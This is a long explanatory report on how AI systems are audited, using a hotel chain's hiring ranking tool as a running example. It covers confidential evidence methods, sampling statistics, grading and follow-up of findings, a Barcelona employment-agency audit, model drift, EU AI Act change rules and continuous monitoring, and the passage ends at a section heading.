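In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the other side's secrets and stays out of decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm can do the same by letting two named people see the training procedure and showing their colleagues only the conclusions. The reliability of the evidence then depends on those two people's judgement, and fewer colleagues can check it.

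Under its 2026 regulation, the Commission uses a similar method when it plans to fine a developer and its file contains other companies' secrets. The developer's named outside lawyers and experts may read the documents but must not show them to the developer. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission.

Redaction protects secrets from people who read the report or the file, while the auditor sees the full text. It is the most widely used of these methods and the easiest to abuse, since a company can black out an embarrassing result as well as a trade secret. Under the same regulation, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A private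 auditor could put similar terms in the contract.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps data and code hidden even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and the enclave runs them together. It releases only the agreed result, with a digital signature showing which code ran. The auditor does not see the model's weights, and the company does not see the test questions, so it cannot train its next model on them.

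The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Brundage and colleagues report that the pilot used OpenMined's PySyft software and enclaves on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. It showed that two organisations could test a model without revealing their secrets to each other, but it did not show that the method works on a leading model at full scale. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

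#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can use one to show that a secret model meets a standard of accuracy or fairness on a given set of test data.

The company first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the weights that ties the company to one exact model. It then runs the model on the test data and produces a proof that the result is correct. For the ranking tool, the company might claim that women reached the shortlist at no less than 80% of the men's rate across 3,000 test applications. If the claim is true and the company follows the procedure, the auditor's software will accept the proof. If the claim is false, the company has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

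ZkAudit, a research system, extends this to training. The developer commits to its data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request further calculations on the committed data and model, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). These might test for censorship or copyrighted material, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). That paper lists the small image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model among those ZkAudit supports. Another system, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, under fairness constraints.

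Proofs about training are still at the prototype stage, partly because training involves so many calculations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies them to large language models. The auditor sees the model's declared design, the test text, a cryptographic commitment and a claimed score, but not the model's weights or intermediate calculations. Checking the proof takes far less computing power than producing it, so an auditor would not need the developer's hardware.

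A valid proof can still mislead if the test applications are unlike the real ones, or if the hotel chain's rankings come from a different model. An auditor would have to choose the test applications and check that the commitment matches the model the chain uses. The provider could not produce the proof alone, because the AI company holds the language model's weights.

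## How does an auditor turn evidence into a finding?

An auditor reaches a finding by comparing evidence with a requirement specific enough that the auditee either meets it or fails it. Lam and colleagues break the work into five steps. The auditor first studies the system and the organisation around it. The auditee then submits documents, from which the auditor forms an initial opinion. Next the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading original messages or watching an employee rerun a calculation, and settles on a final opinion. The last two steps are a public report and a certificate that states the result. In practice the auditor must also grade each failure, hear the auditee's side and later check the corrections.

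### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditor and the hotel chain first agree on a contract that sets out what the audit covers. The audit might include the chain's use of the ranking tool for last year's 40 vacancies but exclude interviews and job offers.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than check the ones a company prefers, and to be free to widen the scope when they find something important. They also recommend that auditors write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. Auditors can do both as long as they don't change the pass marks for existing questions when they add new ones.

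Early conversations can change what the auditor measures. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages, so recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who learns this should tell the colleague doing the statistics. If the hotel chain's recruiters tend to stop after ten names, the auditor should compare men's and women's chances of reaching the top ten as well as the top 20.

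### Rewriting a rule so that an auditor can check it

The rule that a trained recruiter must read an application before the chain rejects it sounds clear, but it leaves at least four things open. The auditor might settle them like this:

| Words in the rule | Condition to check | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "training in the tool's limits" | The recruiter passed the chain's course before the date of the decision | Training records |
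| "must read" | The recruiter opened the CV and the form, and wrote a reason specific to the applicant | Logs, written reasons |
| "before" | The review has an earlier time stamp than the rejection | Logs |
| "rejects" | The applicant was still without an offer when the vacancy closed | List of vacancies and applicants |

The last row matters most. A recruiter who fills a post from the top 20 may never open the other 280 applications. If "rejects" covers only applicants whom a recruiter marks as unsuitable, the chain can comply even if nobody reads most of the applications.

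Published checklists contain some of this rewriting. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, turns articles of the EU's data protection law into questions. The duty to demonstrate compliance becomes, among other things, a yes-or-no question about whether the documents identify the AI component by name, version and date. Another question, whether the chosen model is "appropriate in terms of simplicity and intelligibility", remains as vague as the law.

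Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York's hiring law, each with more detailed conditions beneath it. One condition requires the auditee to list every setting that a customer can change, say which ones affect the results, and justify the default values. Other conditions go beyond the law, such as the requirement to give someone responsibility for bias and enough influence to change the product. This requirement is sensible, since a calculation is hard to trust if nobody is in charge of it. But a company that fails it has not necessarily broken the law, so the auditor's report should state which criteria come from the law and which from the auditor.

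### Which evidence counts for most

The auditor then has to decide how far to believe each piece of evidence. This is a rough ranking for the human-review rule, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's statement | The head of recruitment writes that recruiters read every application | The writer has an interest in the answer and may not know |
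| A document | A review policy | It describes what should happen |
| An interview | A recruiter describes a normal day, without a manager in the room | People forget, or protect themselves |
| Direct observation | The auditor watches recruiters at work | It covers one day, and people behave differently when watched |
| Repeating the test | The auditor compares the time stamps of reviews and rejections | It covers only what the test measures |

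The order can change with the quality of each item. For example, a computer log made at the time of an event is a document, but it usually deserves more weight than a recruiter's later memory of that event.

Accountants have firmer rules on this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if it is an original rather than a copy. Asking employees is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works. An auditor who uses the company's own data must also test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. The hotel chain's auditor could compare its list of applicants with the provider's logs, because a list that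 omits 500 people also omits any breaches that involve them.

Evidence can be reliable but irrelevant. *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained from External Sources*, a PCAOB guide, warns that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable. For example, resubmitting old applications to the ranking tool gives the auditor highly reliable scores but doesn't show whether anyone read the applications.

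Relevance also depends on where the auditor starts. To find missing reviews, the auditor must pick rejected applicants and look for a review of each one. An auditor who starts from the list of completed reviews won't find any missing, because every case on that list has been reviewed.

Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher, and less when each item is better. Adding more evidence of the same poor quality does not help. If recruiters tick "I have read this application" without reading, a thousand ticks are no better than ten as evidence that applications were read. It is better to seek corroboration, meaning agreement between independent sources. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) describes corroborated evidence as less open to error or manipulation than evidence from a single source. When sources disagree, the PCAOB requires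 the auditor to do more work until the matter is resolved.

A breach is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. One unread application among thousands breaks the rule, but it would probably not change a regulator's view of the chain. The auditor therefore needs to set a limit above which breaches would change the overall conclusion. The chain shortlisted 800 of its 12,000 applicants. If it rejected the other 11,200, a limit of 5% would allow 560 people to be rejected without anyone properly reading their applications. Some readers would find that far too many, which is a good reason to state the limit in the report.

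### How many cases to check

The auditor cannot study 11,200 rejections one by one, but a small random sample can support a strong conclusion. Suppose the auditor draws 59 rejections at random and finds that a trained recruiter read every application before it was rejected.

If the true breach rate were 5%, each randomly chosen case would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 were clean would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

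0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048

Such a lucky sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, and less often still if the true rate were higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. With 58 clean cases the figure would be 0.051, just short of the usual standard. A stricter limit needs a much larger sample:

| Random cases checked, with no breach | Breach rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
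| --- | --- |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

#### If the auditor finds one breach

If the auditor finds one breach among the 59, they can no longer rule out a true rate of 5%, because at that rate a sample of 59 would contain at most one breach about 20% of the time. The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 7.8%.

A sample of 93 cases with only one breach would also support the 5% limit, provided that the auditor had planned to check 93 from the start. An auditor who plans to check 59 and adds 34 only after finding a breach gives the chain a second chance to pass. A chain with a true breach rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The difference is small, but it grows each time the auditor extends the sample.

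The auditor should also find out why the breach happened, because a single case in the sample could point to very different problems. The recruiter may have clicked the wrong button once, or may have rejected 400 people in one afternoon.

#### If the company picks the cases

The calculation assumes that every rejection has the same chance of selection, so it does not apply if the hotel chain chooses the 59 cases. A chain that broke the rule in half of its 11,200 rejections could still choose all 59 from the 5,600 that followed it.

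The auditor also cannot apply the formula to cases picked by instinct, because the PCAOB's standard does not allow auditors to project results from specially selected items to the whole population. Checking suspicious cases, such as rejections at three in the morning, is still a good way to find breaches. A sensible plan for the chain would combine a random sample, to estimate the rate, with a separate search of the suspicious cases.

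Conclusions from even a properly random sample depend on the auditor being able to recognise a breach. If the records reveal only half of the breaches, finding none in 59 cases shows only that the true breach rate is below about 10%.

### From a failed check to a corrected fault

#### Grading

Certification auditors usually grade each nonconformity. Under ISO's rules for certification bodies, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can count as a major one, because they suggest that the system itself has failed.

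The grade therefore depends on the cause as well as the damage. The provider of the ranking tool had no test report for the language model's 20 June release. This finding might be minor if an engineer ran the test and lost the file, but it is major if the provider cannot tell when its supplier changes the model, because the next release will also have no test report.

#### Hearing the auditee

The auditor shows the auditee the draft findings before finalising them. Lam and colleagues would let the auditee point out only factual errors and omissions that could have materially affected the report. Brundage and colleagues would also let a company add context and respond to preliminary conclusions, at fixed points in the process. They want the auditor to record the company's objections and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

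The auditor should drop the finding if the chain corrects a fact behind it, for example by showing that the one unread application came from someone who had already withdrawn. If the chain replies that a shortlisting ratio of 74% is close enough to 80%, it is disputing the criterion, and the auditor should print the reply and leave the finding unchanged.

#### Recording the finding

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, worked out what a robustness audit should contain. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. They drew 43 requirements from 74 papers and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted components from outside suppliers, so the team added a 44th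 requirement to cover them.

The survey is better evidence that the list is reasonable than that it works. Some 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Still, they are concrete enough to use. Applied to the ranking tool, they would produce a record like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the ranking tool |
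| --- | --- |
| Claim and pass mark | Women reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the men's rate |
| System and version | Version 4.2, prompt 17, language model release of 20 June |
| Data and conditions | All 6,000 applications to the chain from July to December, top 20 shortlisted |
| Method and evidence | The auditor recalculated the rates from the chain's logs |
| Result | 150 of 3,000 women and 250 of 3,000 men shortlisted, a ratio of 60% |
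| Limits | The auditor could not examine the language model, which belongs to another company |
| Unresolved questions | Whether the new model alone caused the fall |
| Action and retest | The provider tests the release and corrects the tool, then the auditor repeats the calculation on new applications |

The second row ties the finding to one version of the tool, but it is easy to leave out. The row on limits comes from the 44th requirement. Owotogbe and colleagues want the auditor to list the outside components that could affect the result and say how much being unable to examine them weakens the conclusion.

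Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and would give the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

#### Following up

Owotogbe and colleagues also want a running list of problems, each of which stays open until the auditee has fixed or formally accepted it. Problems that are the most serious or affect the most people come first, and the auditor retests each one after the correction.

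An auditor should retest on new cases. If the chain retrains its recruiters after the auditor finds unread applications, the auditor should draw a new random sample from the weeks after the training. Rechecking the same 59 rejections would show only that someone has since dealt with those. The auditor should also check whether the underlying cause has been fixed. The provider could raise the low ratio for now by going back to the model's November release, and still have no procedure for the next release.

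### One full audit: Barcelona's employment agency

Real audits rarely produce findings this tidy. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit that the firm Eticas carried out at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which puts forward job seekers for employers' vacancies. An analyst at the agency turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer makes the final choice.

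The auditors had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. They first divided the process into seven stages, from the arrival of the vacancy to the employer's decision, and noted what could go wrong at each and whether the agency could see it. They compared the registered candidates with the city's labour force. Then they calculated the rate at which each group reached the shortlist and divided it by the rate for the most successful group. They repeated this within salary bands, types of contract, age groups and other categories, and treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. That benchmark is American, and neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical equivalent, so a low ratio in this audit is not a finding that the agency broke the law.

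The totals looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once the auditors split them up:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 101% |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 79% |
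| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 83% |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 103% |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 76% |

Women aged 46 to 55 reached the shortlist at 77% of the rate of men of the same age. People aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of the labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to register them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The auditors could not tell which, and treated that uncertainty as a finding about how auditable the system was.

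Galdón-Clavell sorts the findings by the strength of the evidence, separately from how serious they are. "Robust" findings are based on more than 100,000 entries, have very small p-values, and hold within subgroups. "Indicative" findings are based on small groups or have other possible explanations. For example, non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the men's rate, but the data included only 285 entries for them. The same separation would be useful in compliance audits, because a "major" nonconformity can be based on weak evidence.

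The auditors could not establish who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue's ranking method was a trade secret that even the agency had never seen. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which keywords they used or why they excluded someone. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24% of records gave no gender. The hiring totals looked reassuring, but they are among the audit's less reliable figures because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

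The robust findings may also be somewhat less certain than they look. Standard significance tests treat each of the 497,000 entries as independent, but one person can appear in many of them, which tends to make p-values too small. The gaps in mid-salary and full-time work are probably real, but the 79% ratio is too close to the benchmark to put much weight on which side it falls. The averages also hide that the overall gap in shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

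### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor who had checked only the agency's hiring totals would have reported accurate figures but given readers the wrong impression. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways such abstraction errors happen at AI companies, all of which could occur with a hiring tool.

The first mistake is examining the wrong system. A company may run many versions of a product, and the best-known version often has the fewest problems. If the provider of the ranking tool sells a standard edition and has adapted another for the hotel chain, the chain learns very little from a clean audit of the standard edition.

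The tested configuration can also differ from the one in use. Even with the same model, a different prompt, filter or setting can change the results. For example, the provider might test the tool with names removed from CVs, while the chain has switched that option off. Lam and colleagues' condition about customer settings guards against this, as long as the auditor also checks the settings on the chain's own computers.

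A hiring process can fail a test that each of its stages passes. Suppose women reach the shortlist at 85% of the men's rate, and recruiters then invite shortlisted women to interview at 85% of the rate for shortlisted men. Each stage passes an 80% rule, but over both stages a woman's chance of an interview is only about 72% of a man's (0.85 × 0.85). Two auditors, one at the provider and one at the chain, could therefore each correctly report a pass even though the whole process fails.

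The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public product much better than its internal files. For example, the provider could strictly control who logs in to the ranking tool but keep thousands of old CVs for testing in a folder that every employee can open.

The best protection is to follow real cases through the whole process, as Eticas tried to do, but few auditors have a tested method for it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than 66% were only concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and many audits relied on evidence about single components. If an auditor can examine only one part, the finding should name that part and avoid the word "system".

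### Who decides what "appropriate" means?

The 80% rule sets a numerical threshold, but many legal requirements do not. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two auditors could reasonably apply that word differently. Suppose the ranking tool agrees with experienced recruiters on seven out of ten pairs of applicants. One auditor might accept this level of accuracy after finding that two recruiters agree with each other about as often. Another might reject it after finding that the tool's agreement with recruiters falls to six out of ten for applicants with foreign qualifications.

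Researchers who have tried to apply the Act repeatedly run into this problem. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts reviewed requirements that a software tool had derived from the Act for particular systems. They rated the requirements highly, but some noted that subjective wording left it unclear how much a provider had to do and how to verify it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) asked legal experts to judge the probability of compliance from excerpts resembling technical documentation. A probability may express their view honestly, but a provider needs to know whether it may sell its product. Verma and colleagues also list the lack of harmonised measures among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

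The usual reply is that other professions manage without exact thresholds. The PCAOB requires accountants to gather enough evidence for a "reasonable basis" and lets them judge how many invoices to check. A single accuracy threshold for all high-risk AI would also make little sense, because a tool that ranks job applications and one that reads X-rays perform different tasks and cause different harms when they fail.

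AI auditors, however, have less to guide and check their judgement than accountants do. Accountants have standardised training, a long record of precedents and inspectors who may review their work. Lam and colleagues report that AI auditors mostly learn judgement on the job. They also say that little prevents a company from shopping around for the most lenient auditor, so a firm that interprets "appropriate" strictly may lose clients to one that does not.

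A laboratory can comply with a vaguely worded standard without achieving its aims. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a US standard that requires forensic laboratories to test certain software before using it in casework. The software calculates how strongly a DNA sample links a suspect to a crime. All five test reports that the researchers examined could be read as complying with the standard, but all fell short of its aims. For instance, the standard's authors wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where it had failed in testing, and none of the five did so. The researchers blame undefined terms and verbs such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing. At least one federal judge has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

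The study covers only five reports, and the laboratories were testing their own use of the software, so independent auditors might have read the standard more strictly. But it does suggest that an auditor's judgement needs something specific to test. An auditor could ask the provider to state in advance what level of accuracy it considers appropriate and why, and then judge the reasons as well as the result. A provider would then have trouble justifying a 70% threshold that it chose only because its tool scored 71%.

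Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be easy to try with the ranking tool, by giving two firms the same logs, test reports and interview notes and comparing their findings on accuracy. If the firms often disagreed, a provider's result would depend heavily on which one it hired.

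## When does an audit go out of date?

An audit goes out of date when a change affects something its conclusion depended on, which can happen long before the next audit is due. If the system runs on another company's model, the people relying on the audit may not notice the change.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one fairness audit over 13 months to see how well its results held up. Language models from five companies read start-up pitches and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. GPT-4.1 judged the same founders in September 2025 and September 2026, with identical prompts and the same dated version name. Between the two runs, the pattern across nine effects changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders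 with French names disappeared. A third run five weeks later closely matched the second.

The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because none of the nine changes remained significant after the strictest statistical correction. There is also no record of which version of the model produced the answers in the 2025 run.

A year later, Facchini could no longer access the other three models from 2025. Their successors still favoured elite graduates, but sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's older model gave funded elite founders about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor reduced that gap to about €9,000, but the gap between how often elite and other founders got funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the funding amounts would have reported a large improvement.

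AI companies promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, customers got three months instead of six. A company may therefore retire a model before its next yearly audit is due.

### Calendar, events and continuous checks

Brundage and colleagues would time each check mainly by how fast its subject changes, while also allowing for the risk involved. For the hotel chain, their scheme might look like this:

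| Timing | What it suits | At the hotel chain | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar, once or twice a year | Governance, security, safety culture | Whether recruiters get training and whether anyone has the authority to stop the tool | A change made the day after the audit |
| After an event | Releases, retraining, incidents | A new language model, hotels in a new country, a complaint of discrimination | Changes nobody reports |
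| Continuous and automated | Behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | Shortlisting rates, the model release in the logs, customer settings | Anything the software does not measure |

They also want every conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of those conditions no longer holds. The chain's certificate might cover version 4.2 with prompt 17 and the 3 November model release, for shortlists of 20 in one country. That certificate would have lapsed when the 20 June release went into use, and the chain would have known not to rely on the earlier test. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, adds an expiry date. Under it, the auditor reviews evidence when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first.

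It is hard to decide which changes should make an audit out of date. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed threshold for this, and warn them against overreacting to changes. If every edit to a prompt cancelled the certificate, the provider would have a reason to stop improving its tool or to stop reporting edits. A sensible compromise would be to rerun a short fixed test after every change and call the auditor back only if the results changed by more than an agreed margin.

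Someone also has to notice the change. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the responses did not show it. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Facchini therefore wants every response to identify the version that produced it. That would reveal a replaced model but perhaps not a change in infrastructure, so the provider should also rerun its fixed test on a schedule.

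### How the EU AI Act treats change

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, which may be much cheaper than the first because EU guidance on product rules lets a manufacturer reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

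Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries out this definition on a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and take on a provider's duties. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

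- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts performance between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the supplier's own settings page.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification. Until providers have them, whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote in the first one. Schnurr calls the decision about what to write there a strategic choice. A provider that plans for "any newer model from the same supplier" might replace its model for years without another assessment, as long as the risks stay within the limits it assessed. A provider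 that names a single release might have to reassess the tool whenever a new release affects compliance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a stricter version of this idea to medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

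A similar plan for the ranking tool might allow a new language model only if women still reached the shortlist at no less than 80% of the men's rate on 3,000 test applications. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, while the provider of a hiring tool assesses itself under the AI Act and so approves its own plan.

Under Annex VII in the European Commission's text, providers that use a notified body must tell it before they change the approved quality management system, or change an AI system in a way that could affect its compliance or purpose. They must also report any such changes they discover later. The notified body decides whether a change to the AI system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

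Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including between assessments. The Act does not prescribe a method for this post-market monitoring, though the Commission plans a voluntary template.

These rules cover one system at a time, so they can miss problems that arise from how systems interact. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one supplier's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another supplier's software uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, so the change probably doesn't count as substantial. The recalibration may still make the ward alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm software.

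### The cost of waiting

A simple calculation shows how long a fault can last between audits. Suppose faults arise at random times, audits come every *T* months, and each audit independently catches an existing fault with probability *p*. On average, a fault appears halfway between two audits, so it waits *T*/2 months for the first one. Each audit that misses it adds another *T* months, and the average number of misses is 1/*p* − 1. The average time to detection is therefore:

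*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Chance that each audit catches the fault | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 60% | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 30% | 34 months | 8.5 months |

The hotel chain receives about 1,000 applications a month. If each audit has a 60% chance of detecting a fault, the fault would affect about 14,000 applications before it was found under yearly audits and 3,500 under quarterly ones.

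More frequent audits may each be less thorough, especially if the budget stays the same. Quarterly audits that each have at least a 20% chance of catching a fault still find faults sooner than a yearly audit with a 60% chance.

The independence assumption fails if the auditor repeats the same method. Suppose the method always catches 60% of faults and never catches the other 40%, perhaps because it tests only for differences between men and women. Repeating the audit would then find none of the faults the first one missed. Quarterly audits would find the detectable faults sooner, but changing the tests or the auditor would help more than adding visits.

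Many faults probably arrive with new releases, as the ranking tool's did in June, rather than at random times. Unlike audits at fixed intervals, a test before each release could catch such faults before they affect any applicants.

### A continuous check, step by step

The chain could monitor its applications with the population stability index, a statistic that lenders have long used to detect changes in their applicants. It measures how far the mix of applications has moved from the mix in the test data:

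1. **Set the baseline.** In the provider's test data, 10% of applicants have foreign qualifications and 90% do not.
2. **Measure the current month.** After the chain opens hotels abroad, the shares are 30% and 70%.
3. **Calculate the index.** For each group, subtract the baseline share *b* from the current share *a*, multiply by the natural logarithm of *a*/*b*, and add the results: 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.27.
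4. **Compare it with a threshold.** By convention, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 calls for action.
5. **Investigate.** The provider tests the tool on more applicants with foreign qualifications.

An alarm of this kind shows that last year's test may no longer apply, but it doesn't show that the tool treats anyone badly. The index can also miss a serious failure. When the new language model arrived in June, the women's shortlisting rate could have fallen to 60% of the men's without any change in the mix of applicants. The chain therefore needs to monitor results as well as applications.

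Monitoring results raises the problem of false alarms. In a typical month the chain shortlists only about 67 people, so the ratio moves a good deal by chance. These are approximate figures for three possible alarm rules, assuming equal numbers of male and female applicants:

| When the alarm sounds | False alarms per check, if the true ratio is 90% | Chance of catching a fall to 60%, per check |
| --- | --- | --- |
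| The monthly ratio is below 80% | 28% | 87% |
| The monthly ratio is too far below 80% for chance to be a likely explanation (5% test) | 1% | 25% |
| The same test on three months of data | Under 1% | 65% |

The first rule catches the fault fastest, but it would also set off three or four false alarms a year for a tool that complies. The third rule is probably the best basis for a formal finding, and the chain could check the logs whenever the first is triggered.

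#### Monitoring without seeing sensitive data

Checking results by ethnicity is harder because employers often may not hold the data. The AI Act lets providers use sensitive data to detect bias during development, but has no matching provision for monitoring after release. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround designed with a large European job platform. After applicants have received their results, an independent organisation asks whether they will share details such as ethnicity. It splits each answer into two numbers that are meaningless on their own, sends one to the platform, keeps the other and deletes the original.

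The two organisations' computers then jointly calculate each group's results, without either organisation seeing anyone's answer. The software adds a margin of error and can raise an alert if a gap exceeds a set threshold. The method protects applicants only if both organisations follow the procedure and do not pool their numbers.

The platform's demonstration on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024 took about 46 minutes, so the calculation is fast enough for routine use. It is less clear whether enough applicants would volunteer their details, or whether those who did would be typical.

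*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for continuous auditing that collects evidence automatically. The design has four steps: choosing the audit questions, setting up evidence collection, collecting evidence while the system runs, and analysing and reporting it. The researchers based it on two projects, software that extracts information from environmental permits and a platform for analysing health data. An auditor of the permit software could ask, for example, how its confidence in each type of information had changed over time. Their prototype covered only part of the design, and they had not yet evaluated the whole.

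### How much checking is too much?

Continuous auditing can reduce the work of being audited, because software supplies logs that staff would otherwise have to find for each visit. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists substantial demands. A company must build and maintain the monitoring system, protect the sensitive data it gathers, and acquire digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. Someone must also check the auditing software.

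False alarms add to the work. If the hotel chain applied the loosest alarm rule to ten measures with similar random variation, it would have to investigate about 34 false alarms a year. Staff would probably soon start closing alerts without reading them, and auditors who receive the same clean report every month may stop reading it closely. Owotogbe and colleagues sensibly recommend that someone check each automated alert before treating it as evidence of a fault, but this only works if there are few enough alerts to check.

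Frequent audits are also less useful if the auditee can prepare for each one. In a simulation from *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a company that knew the audit dates could misreport between them without being caught. Keeping the dates private exposed the simpler strategies tested.

Surprise visits also have drawbacks, since the head of recruitment may be away and the auditor may need permission to see applicants' data. They are most useful for checking things that people can change for a day, such as how carefully recruiters read applications. The auditor could announce the annual visit for interviews and documents, then choose without warning which day to watch recruiters and which weeks of logs to examine. EU medical device law already requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer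 at least once every five years, on top of their yearly audits.

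## What have yearly audits found in New York and the European Union?

Yearly audits have been compulsory in New York City and the EU for long enough to show how they work in practice. In New York, few employers have published a bias audit, and many of the published audits use incomplete data. The EU knows which platforms must be audited, but auditors have tested the same duties in very different ways, and some of their tests had little chance of detecting a breach.

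### How New York measures bias

Audits under Local Law 144 centre on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, and the men's is 1.

American employers usually compare the result with the four-fifths rule, the source of the 80% rule in the hotel chain's audit. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 only has to publish the figure.

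### What the ratio leaves out

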